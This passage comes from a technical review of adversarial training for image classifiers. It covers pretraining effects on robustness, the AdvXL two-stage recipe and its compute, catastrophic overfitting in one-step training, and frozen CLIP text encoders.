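Liu and colleagues attacked normally trained models with AutoAttack and found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K made ViTs and ConvNeXts more robust but Swin transformers less robust. They suggest that ViTs pick up fewer misleading features when trained on more data because they have few built-in assumptions about images.

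Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) reported a less favourable result in *Robust ART*. They trained convolutional networks and ViTs with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, with other settings unchanged, and pretraining lowered adversarial robustness in both. Their measure was stricter in one respect, since it counts an image as robust only if the model withstands a whole collection of attacks, and the change to the image is measured differently across the attacks. Pretraining did help a great deal on naturally difficult photographs. It raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 3.8% to 23.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered images that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong.

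These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of starting weights, because the attacks are much weaker than the ones used in adversarial training. Tang and colleagues' normally trained ViT-B/16 withstood every attack in the collection on 22% of images at their smallest setting, with an l-infinity limit of 0.5/255, and on 0.06% at the middle setting, with a limit of 2/255. At 4/255, a normally trained model has almost no robustness for pretraining to change.

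The Swin results also show that pretraining can affect robustness differently under normal and adversarial training. ImageNet-21K pretraining made normally trained Swins less robust, but the Swin-B that began adversarial training from such weights ended up as robust as the one that began from random weights. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions about normally trained models to normal training.

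### Fragile features carried over by pretraining

Starting from robust weights might help even if pretraining on more data does not. This idea predates the ImageNet experiments. In 2019, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika reported that adversarial training during both pretraining and fine-tuning gave more robustness than adversarial training on the target dataset alone. A year later, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, as a way to prepare models for adversarial fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues note that this early work used CIFAR-10 and other low-resolution images.

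One argument for robust weights is that normal ones pass on their weaknesses. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks without adversarial training on seven small datasets, starting from either random or normal ImageNet weights. They attacked the networks with PGD-10 at a limit of 0.5, apparently half a brightness level out of 255. On CIFAR-10, both networks classified about 95% of clean images correctly. Under attack, accuracy fell to 57.3% for the randomly initialized network and 1.3% for the pretrained one.

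To trace the cause, they computed universal perturbations, single patterns that push most images towards a chosen class. Such a pattern works only if the network responds to the features in it. Patterns computed on the ImageNet model sharply reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from random weights. On a synthetic dataset of letters, patterns computed on the fine-tuned network also fooled it from the first batches of fine-tuning. The network had not yet had time to learn the fragile features from the new data, so they must have come with the pretrained weights.

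Zhang and colleagues also measured how steeply the network's features change around each image:

$$\mathrm{LL}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

Here f(x) is the list of features the network computes for image x, and n is the number of images. The fraction divides the change in the features by the size of the change to the pixels, and the maximum is taken over all pixel changes within the limit. On the letter images, the average was 367 for a network trained on ImageNet and 33 for one trained on the letters, so the features learned from photographs were more than ten times as sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

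The problem was smaller in larger networks. Averaged over the seven datasets, accuracy under attack after ordinary fine-tuning was 16.7% for the ResNet-18 and 29.6% for a much wider network with 101 layers. The source data also mattered. Zhang and colleagues pretrained one network on 50,000 ImageNet animal photographs and another on the same number of CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned both to recognize pets. The network pretrained on ImageNet was more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack. Richer source images can teach both more useful features and more fragile ones.

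### Normal and robust weights under adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning should remove fragile features, so starting with them need not affect the final model. The Swin-B results suggest that they have little effect on ImageNet. Small datasets give the network less opportunity to replace these features. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on seven such datasets, using adversarial training for both pretraining and fine-tuning gave higher accuracy under attack on six of them than adversarially fine-tuning normally pretrained weights. Accuracy was 64.5% against 31.6% on the pet dataset, and 86.9% against 74.5% on CIFAR-10.

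Robust weights, however, lowered clean accuracy on five of the seven datasets, for example from 90.6% to 81.3% on flowers. NICO, a dataset of animals and vehicles, was the only one where they also lowered accuracy under attack, from 80.9% to 76.7%. Zhang and colleagues got better results on five datasets by starting from robust weights and adding the steepness measure to the fine-tuning loss as a penalty.

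Hua and colleagues used stronger attacks and larger networks, and found that robust weights improved both clean and robust accuracy in all four comparisons. Robust accuracy rose by only 1.2 points for the ViT-B on CIFAR-10, but by 14.4 points for the Swin-B on Caltech256. Caltech256 has far fewer training images, which is consistent with the view that adversarial fine-tuning needs plenty of data to make up for starting from normal weights. The comparison favours the robust weights because they had already received about 300 epochs of adversarial training on ImageNet, which the normal weights had not. It therefore measures the benefit of using existing robust weights, not the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

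Fine-tuning can also easily remove the robustness of the starting weights. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the robust Swin-B on Caltech256 without attacks, clean accuracy reached 87.9% but robust accuracy fell to 0.2%. When they froze the network and trained only a new final layer (linear probing), clean accuracy was 85.0% and robust accuracy was 47.1%. Linear probing with attacks raised robust accuracy to 54.5%, compared with 49.1% for adversarially fine-tuning the whole network.

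They explain that linear probing does not distort the robust features, because it updates only the final layer. Their own method, robust linear initialization, therefore begins with it and has two stages:

1. Freeze the robust network and adversarially train only the final layer.
2. Unfreeze the network and continue adversarial training from there, usually with a lower learning rate.

Across five datasets, this raised the Swin-B's average robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 40.0% to 46.3%, and clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.0%. Two-thirds of the robustness gain came from one dataset, Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. The photographs in that dataset come from ImageNet, so the starting model had probably seen many of them. Linear probing alone reached 45.5% there, so the second stage added almost nothing. On the other four datasets, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 6.3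 points and averaged 2.6.

The first stage can use ordinary linear probing, without attacks, which takes much less time. Robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning was then 1.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points lower on Caltech256 than with attacks in the first stage. On Caltech256, this was still 3.7 points better than starting with a random final layer.

A more robust starting model does not always produce a more robust fine-tuned model. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-T for 20 epochs on other datasets and compared it with Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-S. At 8/255, the ConvNeXt-T led by 4.6 points on ImageNet and by 3.0 points on a dataset of flowers photographed at full resolution. On CIFAR-10 the two were practically equal, at 56.0% and 56.1%, though the ConvNeXt-T was more accurate on clean images.

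If a first robust ImageNet-1K model is to start from robust weights, those weights must come from adversarial training on other images, because training robust weights on ImageNet-1K would already produce such a model. The web is by far the largest source of other images.

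## Cheap adversarial pretraining followed by strong fine-tuning

Standard adversarial training takes too much compute to run on web-scale image data, so Wang and colleagues split training into two stages and used nearly all the images in the first, pretraining, which needs little compute per image. With this method, AdvXL, they trained the billion-parameter ViT-g to 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record, held by a Swin-L.

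### The two stages

On ImageNet-1K, the default version of AdvXL works as follows:

1. Start from random weights.
2. Pretrain on 256 million images, counting repeats, which is 200 epochs. Shrink each image to 112 by 112 pixels, alter it with PGD-1, and update the weights on the altered image. The single attack step has size 4/255, the same as the limit.
3. Fine-tune on another 38.4 million images, or 30 epochs, at 224 by 224 pixels. Alter each one with PGD-3, again with steps of 4/255.

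A ViT can move from small to large images because it applies the same weights to every token. Only the position vectors have to change, and developers usually interpolate the new ones from the old ones. Swin transformers are less flexible because they compute attention within 7 by 7 windows, and a 112-pixel image leaves only a 3 by 3 grid in the last layers. Wang and colleagues could not train a Swin transformer effectively on small images without changing its design.

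For the two largest models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, the first stage uses web images and a loss that compares each image with its caption. The schedule that Wang and colleagues publish with their code has 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 pixels, and finally 6.4 million at 336 pixels, which is five epochs of ImageNet-1K. With 14-pixel patches, the three sizes give 36, 256 and 576 patch tokens per image. These models use two attack steps in pretraining instead of one.

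### Earlier uses of weak attacks and small images

AdvXL combines two older ideas. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation needed for attacks. *Fast is better than free* describes a simpler approach that takes a single large PGD step from a random starting point and needs far fewer epochs than the free method.

On ImageNet, 15 epochs of this fast method took 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The free method took 52 hours, or 39 with the same low-precision arithmetic. At 4/255, robust accuracy under 50-step PGD was 30.2% for the fast method and 31.1% for the free one.

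On ImageNet, the fast method also trained on progressively larger images. It resized images to 160 pixels for the first six epochs and 352 pixels for the next six, then used whole images for the last three. An epoch took 20 minutes in the first phase and 96 in the last. Two years later, *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) described variable-resolution training as unusable with ViTs, but AdvXL shows that it can work.

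AdvXL's long pretraining on very small images comes from CLIPA, a method for training CLIP without adversarial attacks. Three of the four AdvXL researchers had published CLIPA a year earlier. In *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*, Li, Wang and Xie (2023) pretrained a ViT-H/14 on 12.8 billion image-text pairs at 84 pixels and fine-tuned it briefly at 224. The model reached 77.9% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for a CLIP model trained on full-size images from the same dataset, and used about one fifteenth of the computation. A longer version of the schedule ended at 336 pixels, so it used the same three image sizes as AdvXL's largest models.

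Larger models also lost less accuracy when Li and colleagues shrank the images. Cutting the input from 197 tokens to 17 lowered zero-shot accuracy by 6.2 points for a ViT-S, 4.3 for a ViT-B and 3.0 for a ViT-L. If the same is true of adversarial training, it makes sense to use the smallest images for the largest models, as AdvXL does. However, Wang and colleagues compared image sizes only on a ViT-B.

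### Three ways to reduce the number of tokens

Besides shrinking the image, Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of masking. Random masking drops patches at random, and the network processes only the rest. Block masking keeps one large connected block of patches and drops the rest. Every ViT-B/16 in the table had the same fine-tuning on full-size images with PGD-3, and only the pretraining input differed. The compute column covers pretraining alone.

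| Pretraining input | Relative compute | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, 224 pixels | 1.0 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Block masking, half kept | 0.5 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Random masking, half kept | 0.5 | 72.0 | 51.9 |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| Block masking, a quarter kept | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Random masking, a quarter kept | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |
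| Resized to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |

At a quarter of the compute, resizing lowers robust accuracy by 2.0 points, block masking by 5.2 and random masking by 8.0. Resizing to 112 pixels gives better results than either kind of masking does with twice as many tokens.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much information each method keeps. Masking removes whole regions, so the network may have to learn "dog" from a picture missing most of the dog. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine detail but keeps the whole scene. Each 16-pixel patch of the small image covers a 32-pixel square of the original. Block masking does better than random masking, probably because the patches it keeps form a connected piece of the picture, often with the main object in it.

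Random masking became popular through masked image modelling, where the network fills in the missing parts. Li and colleagues point out that hiding a lot of information helps in that task, whereas CLIP needs as much information as possible to tell images apart. The same argument applies to a classifier. In their test, a ViT-L trained as part of CLIP reached 68.9% zero-shot accuracy with resizing, 68.5% with block masking and 67.6% with random masking, all with about a quarter of the tokens.

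The methods rank in the same order as in adversarial training, but the best and worst are only 1.3 points apart, compared with 6.0 points of robust accuracy for the ViT-B. Adversarial training may be more sensitive to lost information, but the CLIP model was also larger and saw ten times as many images, so the cause of the smaller gap is unclear.

Resizing may have another advantage for robust models. Small pixel changes can disturb fine textures more easily than most other features, so a robust classifier has to rely on them less. Blurring them during pretraining might therefore do little harm, but nobody has tested this explanation.

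The full-size stage matters for these results. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B with one-step attacks and randomly dropped 40% of the patches throughout training. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 50.6% to 37.0% at a perturbation limit of 2/255, and from 33.6% to 30.1% at 4/255.

They then tried dropping the tokens that had the least influence on the others, as measured by the attention weights. Each layer removed 10% of the remaining tokens, which saved about 40% of the computation. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose to 34.9%, and training took 56 hours instead of 86. Wang and colleagues did not include token dropping in their comparison, so it is unknown whether it would do better than resizing in a two-stage recipe.

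### Attack strength in each stage

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps in one stage at a time. The ViT-B/16 models in this table all used 112-pixel images in pretraining and 224-pixel images in fine-tuning.

| Steps in pretraining | Steps in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8 | 52.5 |
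| 1 | 2 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0 | 50.6 |

Using three attack steps instead of one in pretraining doubled the computation and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points without improving robust accuracy. In fine-tuning, a second step added 1.7 points of robust accuracy and a third added only 0.2, but going from one step to three lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points.

The small perturbation limit probably explains why one attack step is enough for most of the training, which is consistent with what Mądry and colleagues found for small limits. AdvXL uses the same weak-to-strong order of attacks as *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, but trains for much longer.

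Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained at 112 pixels reached 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning on full-size images with PGD-3 raised these to 73.0% and 52.5%. Fine-tuning with PGD-1 instead brought robust accuracy to 50.6%, so full-size images and extra training accounted for 11.3 points of the 13.2-point gain, and the additional attack steps for 1.9. For a model pretrained at 160 pixels, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 53.9% but hardly changed clean accuracy.

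Wang and colleagues report that spending the fine-tuning compute on longer pretraining instead gave significantly worse results, though they don't give the numbers. They say fine-tuning took about 60% as much compute as pretraining, but their schedules imply a higher figure.

### How the compute figures are calculated

Wang and colleagues list a single compute total for each model. A simple formula reproduces these totals:

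$$C=\sum_{s} N_s\,F(r_s)\,(K_s+1)$$

For each stage s, N is the number of images processed, F(r) is the compute for one forward pass on an r × r pixel image, and K is the number of attack steps. The added 1 is the pass that updates the weights. Li and colleagues measured CLIPA's compute as the compute per forward pass times the number of images, so the formula adds only the attack passes to their measure.

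The forward cost depends mainly on the number of tokens, p. Leaving out minor terms, Wu and colleagues give the operations in one transformer layer as:

$$12\,p\,d^2+2\,p^2 d$$

Here d is the number of values per token. The first term covers the parts of the layer that process each token separately, and the second covers the comparisons between tokens. A ViT-B has 768 values per token and 196 patch tokens at 224 pixels, which gives 1.39 billion operations for the first term and 0.06 billion for the second. The comparisons are only about 4% of the total, so processing a quarter of the tokens takes about a quarter of the computation.

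MMPretrain, a library of image models, lists a forward cost of 17.6 GFLOPs, or billion operations, for a ViT-B at 224 pixels. At 112 pixels the cost is about 4.4. The total for the default recipe is then:

- Pretraining: 256 million × 4.4 × 2 = 2.25 billion GFLOPs.
- Fine-tuning: 38.4 million × 17.6 × 4 = 2.70 billion GFLOPs.

The sum is 4.95 billion, which matches the listed total of 0.5 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs. So the "short" second stage takes 120% as much compute as pretraining. One caption gives the second stage's length as 20 epochs instead of 30. That would lower the ratio to 80%, still above the stated 60%, and the total would round to 0.4 × 10¹⁰. If the longer pretraining run received only 60% more compute, it used less than the fine-tuned model it was compared with.

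Pretraining uses most of the compute only when the first stage is very long. The ViT-g has 1,013 million parameters, and Hugging Face's *Model card for eva_giant_patch14_224.clip_ft_in1k* lists 267.2 billion operations for a ViT of practically the same size at 224 pixels. The operation counts at the other two image sizes follow from the number of patches.

| Stage of ViT-g training | Images | Pixels per side | GFLOPs per forward pass | Passes per image | Total (10¹⁰ GFLOPs) |
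|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with PGD-2 | 5.12 billion | 84 | 37.6 | 3 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuning with PGD-3 | 38.4 million | 224 | 267.2 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Final stage with PGD-3 | 6.4 million | 336 | 601 | 4 | 1.5 |

The unrounded figures for the three stages add up to the listed total of 63.4, and pretraining accounts for 91% of it. If the ViT-H has the usual 632 million parameters, the same calculation gives 39.7, compared with a listed 39.6.

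These totals are useful for comparing models but understate the real number of operations, because they count a multiplication and an addition as one operation and each forward-backward pass as only a forward pass.

### How much compute AdvXL saves

Wang and colleagues estimate that training on all 5.12 billion images at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much computation as AdvXL used. For the ViT-g at 224 pixels with PGD-3, the formula gives 5.12 billion × 267.2 × 4, or 547 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, which is only 8.6 times what AdvXL used.

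The ViT-g total is about 20 times AdvXL's only if every image has 336 pixels per side. Such an image has 2.25 times as many patches as a 224-pixel one. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) confirms that a large ViT's computation grows nearly in proportion to image area. For the two-billion-parameter ViT-G, going from 224 to 384 pixels multiplies the area by 2.94 and the computation by 2.96. At 336 pixels, the ViT-g total would be about 1,230 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, or 19 times AdvXL's.

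The lower factor is more useful because AdvXL uses 336-pixel images only for a brief final stage, and the earlier robust models were trained at 224 pixels. The estimate of 250 times the computation of the earlier Swin-L also assumes 336-pixel images, and it falls to about 100 times at 224 pixels. The actual AdvXL run took 12 times as much computation as the Swin-L.

Most of the reduction in compute comes from using small images. An 84-pixel image has about one seventh as many patches as a 224-pixel image, while going from PGD-3 to PGD-2 only reduces the number of passes from four to three. For the ViT-B on ImageNet-1K, the whole recipe takes about a quarter of the compute of full-size PGD-3 training on the same number of images.

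All these factors compare training runs on equal numbers of images, not runs that reach equal robustness. In the ViT-B test, pretraining on small images lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. A ViT-g trained at full size throughout might also have ended up more robust, or reached the same robustness with fewer images. The saving at equal robustness could therefore be less than a factor of 8.6.

### Catastrophic overfitting

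Partway through training with a one-step attack, a network can suddenly lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. *Fast is better than free* named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

Small changes to the training attack can cause this failure. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, a network trained with one-step attacks from a random starting point and a step of 8/255 reached 44.0% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD. A step of 10/255 raised this to 46.1%, but a step of 16/255 lowered it to 0%. Starting the attack from the clean image also gave 0%. Clean accuracy was between 84% and 86% in all four cases, so it did not reveal the failure.

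Both failed versions change nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. The network trains on few smaller changes, so it can learn to resist only changes of the maximum size. PGD then succeeds with smaller ones.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in a network that had failed during training at 8/255. When they attacked it with single steps of different sizes, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at the larger step of 6/255. They conclude that a fixed, fairly large step contributes to the failure. Their method, SORA, draws random step sizes and adjusts their range during training.

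*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation for the failure, that the network overfits to the attack pattern as it would to a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. This could explain why accuracy on attacked images sometimes exceeds clean accuracy, as Teymourian and colleagues note. The attack uses the correct label to compute its changes to the image, so the network may be able to infer the label from those changes.

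In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain one-step attacks and saved the model every 100 batches to examine its weights. Between two consecutive saves, robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A repeat with more frequent saves narrowed the collapse to a window of about 75 batches.

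Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and tested points on the line between the average and the current weights:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar{w}+\alpha\,(w-\bar{w}),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Here w is the current set of weights and w̄ is the average. Along the lines to collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Training lowers the loss, so it does very little to bring the weights back. Pan resets the weights to their average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops. Combined with a modified loss, the resets prevented collapse in every run, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs had collapsed without them. The resets do not prevent collapse in plain one-step training, where the average eventually drifts too.

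### Detecting the failure during training

*Fast is better than free* recommends testing one batch of training images with five-step PGD after each epoch and stopping if robust accuracy suddenly drops. The test attack has to be strong enough to reveal the drop. After one collapse, Pan still measured 86% robust accuracy with a three-step attack, although PGD-10 defeated the network.

Teymourian and colleagues propose a measure that needs almost no extra computation. It compares the direction of the loss gradient before and after the attack step:

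$$\text{PertAlign}=\cos\Big(\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big),\ \nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x'+\delta),y\big)\Big)$$

Here x′ is the image after the random start and δ is the attack step. The measure stays stable while the loss is nearly linear around the image, because the two gradients point in similar directions, and falls when the loss surface bends. One-step training already computes the first gradient, and the second needs only a small extension of the backward pass for the weight update. In one CIFAR-10 run, the measure began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and multi-step attacks visibly separated.

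The timing of tests matters more with web data. The ViT-g processed 5.12 billion images from a set of about 1.3 billion, so pretraining lasted fewer than four epochs. A test after each epoch would come far too late to catch a collapse that takes 75 batches.

### Evidence on whether AdvXL avoids the failure

Wang and colleagues never mention catastrophic overfitting, but their results show that three of their models had not collapsed in this way by the end of training. The ViT-B trained with PGD-1 in both stages had 50.6% accuracy under PGD-20, and the two models that skipped fine-tuning had 39.3% and 43.2%. A collapsed model would score close to zero, and 20 steps should be enough to reveal a collapse.

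Adversarial training with one-step attacks does not always work this well. Wu and colleagues used one-step attacks on ViTs with random starting points and a perturbation limit of 2/255. They repeated one run three times and found training very unstable, with accuracy occasionally dropping to zero. Large models had trouble more often than small ones. Their ViT-B reached 33.6% accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255, 17 points below Wang and colleagues' model trained with PGD-1 in both stages.

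Several parts of AdvXL could have helped prevent a collapse, but nobody has tested which ones do. Wu and colleagues found that dropping patches made training steadier, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. AdvXL also processes fewer tokens during pretraining, though it does this by resizing images rather than dropping patches. It also uses stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers.

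The evidence is weaker for larger models. Wang and colleagues also pretrained ViT-L models with PGD-1, on up to 2.56 billion images, but reported the models' robustness only after fine-tuning with PGD-3. A collapse during pretraining could therefore go unnoticed, because a collapsed model would resemble a normally trained one, which adversarial training can make robust. A complete collapse is unlikely for the ViT-L trained on the most images, because its final robust accuracy was 62.2% under PGD-20, higher than a 30-epoch run from normally trained weights would probably reach.

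The ViT-H and ViT-g results provide no evidence about one-step training, since both models used PGD-2 throughout pretraining. Wang and colleagues do not explain why they used a second step, which had brought no benefit in their ViT-B test. They may have wanted to avoid instability in large ViTs. With PGD-1, the total compute for ViT-g would have been about 44 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs instead of 63.4 × 10¹⁰.

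## Learning from web captions with a frozen text encoder

Without class labels, the classification loss is undefined for web images, so it can't be used to train the classifier or to find adversarial perturbations with PGD.

One solution is to extract class labels from the captions, as SuperClass and CatLIP do in ordinary training. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), who mention both methods in *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders*, object that this discards word order. Wang and colleagues instead use a CLIP text encoder to turn each caption into a vector, and train the image encoder to match images with these vectors.

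### The contrastive loss

For a batch of n image-caption pairs, AdvXL uses the same loss as CLIP:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Here uᵢ is the vector for image i and vᵢ is the vector for its caption. The model divides every vector by its own length, so the dot product of an image vector and a caption vector is their cosine similarity. Without this step, the model could lower the loss just by making its vectors longer.

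The temperature τ determines how much a difference in similarity matters. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to another. At a temperature of 1, its own caption gets 1.2 times the weight of the other, and at 0.1 it gets 7.4 times the weight. AdvXL learns the temperature during training.

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for picking image i's caption from the n captions, with the caption vectors as the weights of the classifier's final layer. The second term is the corresponding loss for picking caption i's image from the n images. The other pairs in the batch supply the wrong answers, so training doesn't require a predefined list of classes.

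AdvXL follows the CLIPA recipe on web data. Li and colleagues trained CLIPA with batches of about 32,000 image-caption pairs. In a batch that large, some of the captions counted as wrong for an image probably describe it accurately. If two photographs both show a dog on a beach, for example, the loss still pushes each one away from the other's caption.

### An attack on a batch of three

For example, a batch might contain three photographs with the captions "a dog on a beach", "a red bicycle" and "a bowl of soup". If every image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to the other two, and the temperature is 0.1, each image's own caption gets a probability of 79%, and all six terms of the loss equal 0.24.

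Now an attack changes the pixels of the dog photograph. Its similarity to the dog caption falls to 0.15, its similarity to the bicycle caption rises to 0.25, and its similarity to the soup caption stays at 0.10. Three of the six terms change:

| Term of the loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dog image, choosing among captions | 0.24 | 1.46 |
| Dog caption, choosing among images | 0.24 | 0.79 |
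| Bicycle caption, choosing among images | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Each of the other three | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average (the loss) | 0.24 | 0.59 |

The model now assigns the dog image's own caption a probability of only 23%. The loss term for the bicycle caption also rises, even though the bicycle image is unchanged, because the dog image now matches that caption more closely than before.

The gradient shows which way an attack pushes the image vector. For the term in which image i chooses among captions, and leaving out the effect of normalization, it is:

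$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_i}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_j p_j v_j-v_i\Big)$$

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model currently assigns to caption j for the image. The attack raises the loss by moving the image embedding away from its own caption and towards the others, especially those with high probabilities. On ImageNet, the attack always has the same 999 wrong classes to move towards, whereas the wrong captions depend on the batch, and a larger batch is more likely to contain one close to the image.

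### One training step

A step of AdvXL's web pretraining has three parts:

1. The text encoder turns the captions into vectors. It does so only once per batch, because the attack changes only the images.
2. PGD alters the shrunken images to raise the contrastive loss, using the image encoder and the fixed caption vectors.
3. An ordinary update on the altered images changes only the image encoder's weights.

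Wang and colleagues write the whole objective as:

$$\min_{\theta_I}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_I,f_T,x_i+\delta_i,t_i\big)$$

The image encoder f_I has weights θ_I, the text encoder f_T is fixed, and tᵢ is the caption of image xᵢ. The loss links all the pairs in a batch, so the best attack on one image depends on the other images and captions, even though the formula appears to give each image its own worst case.

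AdvXL starts its image encoder from random weights and uses only the text encoder from CLIP. Liu and colleagues had found CLIP's image encoder to be a poor starting point for adversarial training. The text encoder never processes pixels, so it cannot directly pass on the kind of fragile image features that Zhang and colleagues traced to normal pretraining.

### What a frozen text encoder saves

Freezing the text encoder saves little computation, even though it removes the encoder's backward pass. A forward pass of a ViT-L on a 112-pixel image takes about 15 billion operations. Li and colleagues' matching text encoder has 109 million parameters and by default reads at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) per caption, so its forward pass takes at most 3.5 billion operations. A backward pass that updates weights takes about twice the computation of a forward pass. With one attack step per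 image, freezing therefore saves at most about 8% of pretraining computation.

The saving is larger in ordinary training, which has no attack passes. Yang and colleagues trained an image encoder against a fixed text encoder and computed all the caption vectors in advance, so the text encoder did not have to run during training. Compared with training both encoders, this reduced computation by 25.5% for captions of 77 tokens and memory use by 6.8%. Eight H800 GPUs could process 100 million captions a day, even though the text encoder was a large language model.

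The greater benefit of freezing for AdvXL may be that the image encoder gets useful, stable targets from the first step. In ordinary CLIP training, both encoders start from random weights, and the caption vectors keep changing while the image encoder is trained to match them. Adversarial attacks would disrupt this further. Wang and colleagues did not train a text encoder alongside a robust image encoder for comparison, so nobody knows how much freezing helps.

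### What it assumes

The method works only if the fixed vectors arrange captions by meaning, because the image encoder cannot separate two captions that have nearly the same vector. Yang and colleagues found that language models generally made poor text encoders unless first fine-tuned to compare texts. In ordinary training with a suitable frozen encoder, a ViT-B/16 reached 58.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after 1.28 billion images, compared with 58.4% when both encoders were trained together. The two text encoders also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing.

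CLIP's text encoders are known to be weak at representing word order and which property belongs to which object. Yang and colleagues tested this with pairs of captions such as "a sandwich on a white plate on a wooden table" and "a sandwich on a wooden plate on a white table". Their model picked the correct caption 6.8 percentage points more often than CLIP did, averaged over seven tests of this kind. An image encoder that learns from frozen CLIP vectors gets little training signal for such distinctions. This limitation should hardly matter for ImageNet, where the task is to name one object.

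The method also relies on the captions describing the images, but web captions often contain irrelevant words. Li and colleagues shortened captions from 32 tokens to 16 or 8, giving priority to nouns and then adjectives. The zero-shot accuracy of their ViT-B and ViT-L models rose, which they take as a sign that the text is noisy.

AdvXL trains only against changes to images. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) also froze a text encoder trained on unaltered data when they trained the robust CLIP model ΔCLIP in *Double Visual Defense*, and they left attacks on text to future research. AdvXL's finished ImageNet classifier has no text input for an attacker to change.

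### The size of the text encoder

Wang and colleagues tested whether a larger text encoder gives better targets. They trained a ViT-L/16 on LAION-400M with each of three CLIPA text encoders, then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet-1K. With the Base, Large and Huge text encoders, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3%, and clean accuracy was 80.6%, 80.5% and 80.6%. They concluded that the choice of text encoder hardly matters and used one in the same size class as the image encoder.

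*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that text encoder size can matter in ordinary CLIP training, where a larger encoder can even lower zero-shot accuracy. But a zero-shot classifier needs its text encoder at test time, whereas AdvXL discards it before the final test. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned all three of their models for 30 epochs with the same ImageNet labels, which could have evened out earlier differences. They did not report zero-shot accuracy before fine-tuning, where a better text encoder would have had the most visible effect.

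The test covers only well-trained text encoders from a single project. It shows that a Base encoder is large enough for a ViT-L, but not how good the caption vectors have to be.

### From captions to ImageNet classes

After web pretraining, the image encoder produces vectors that match captions, but an ImageNet classifier must produce 1,000 scores. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial pretraining with CLIP's text encoder as a zero-shot classifier, followed by robust fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning replaces the captions with ImageNet's labels, and the contrastive loss with ordinary cross-entropy for both the attack and the weight update.

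The new final layer needs one list of weights per class. For the ViT-g, this is 1,000 lists of 1,408 numbers, or 0.1% of the model's parameters. There are two common ways to choose their starting values:

- Random values. The layer then has to learn all 1,000 classes from the labelled images.
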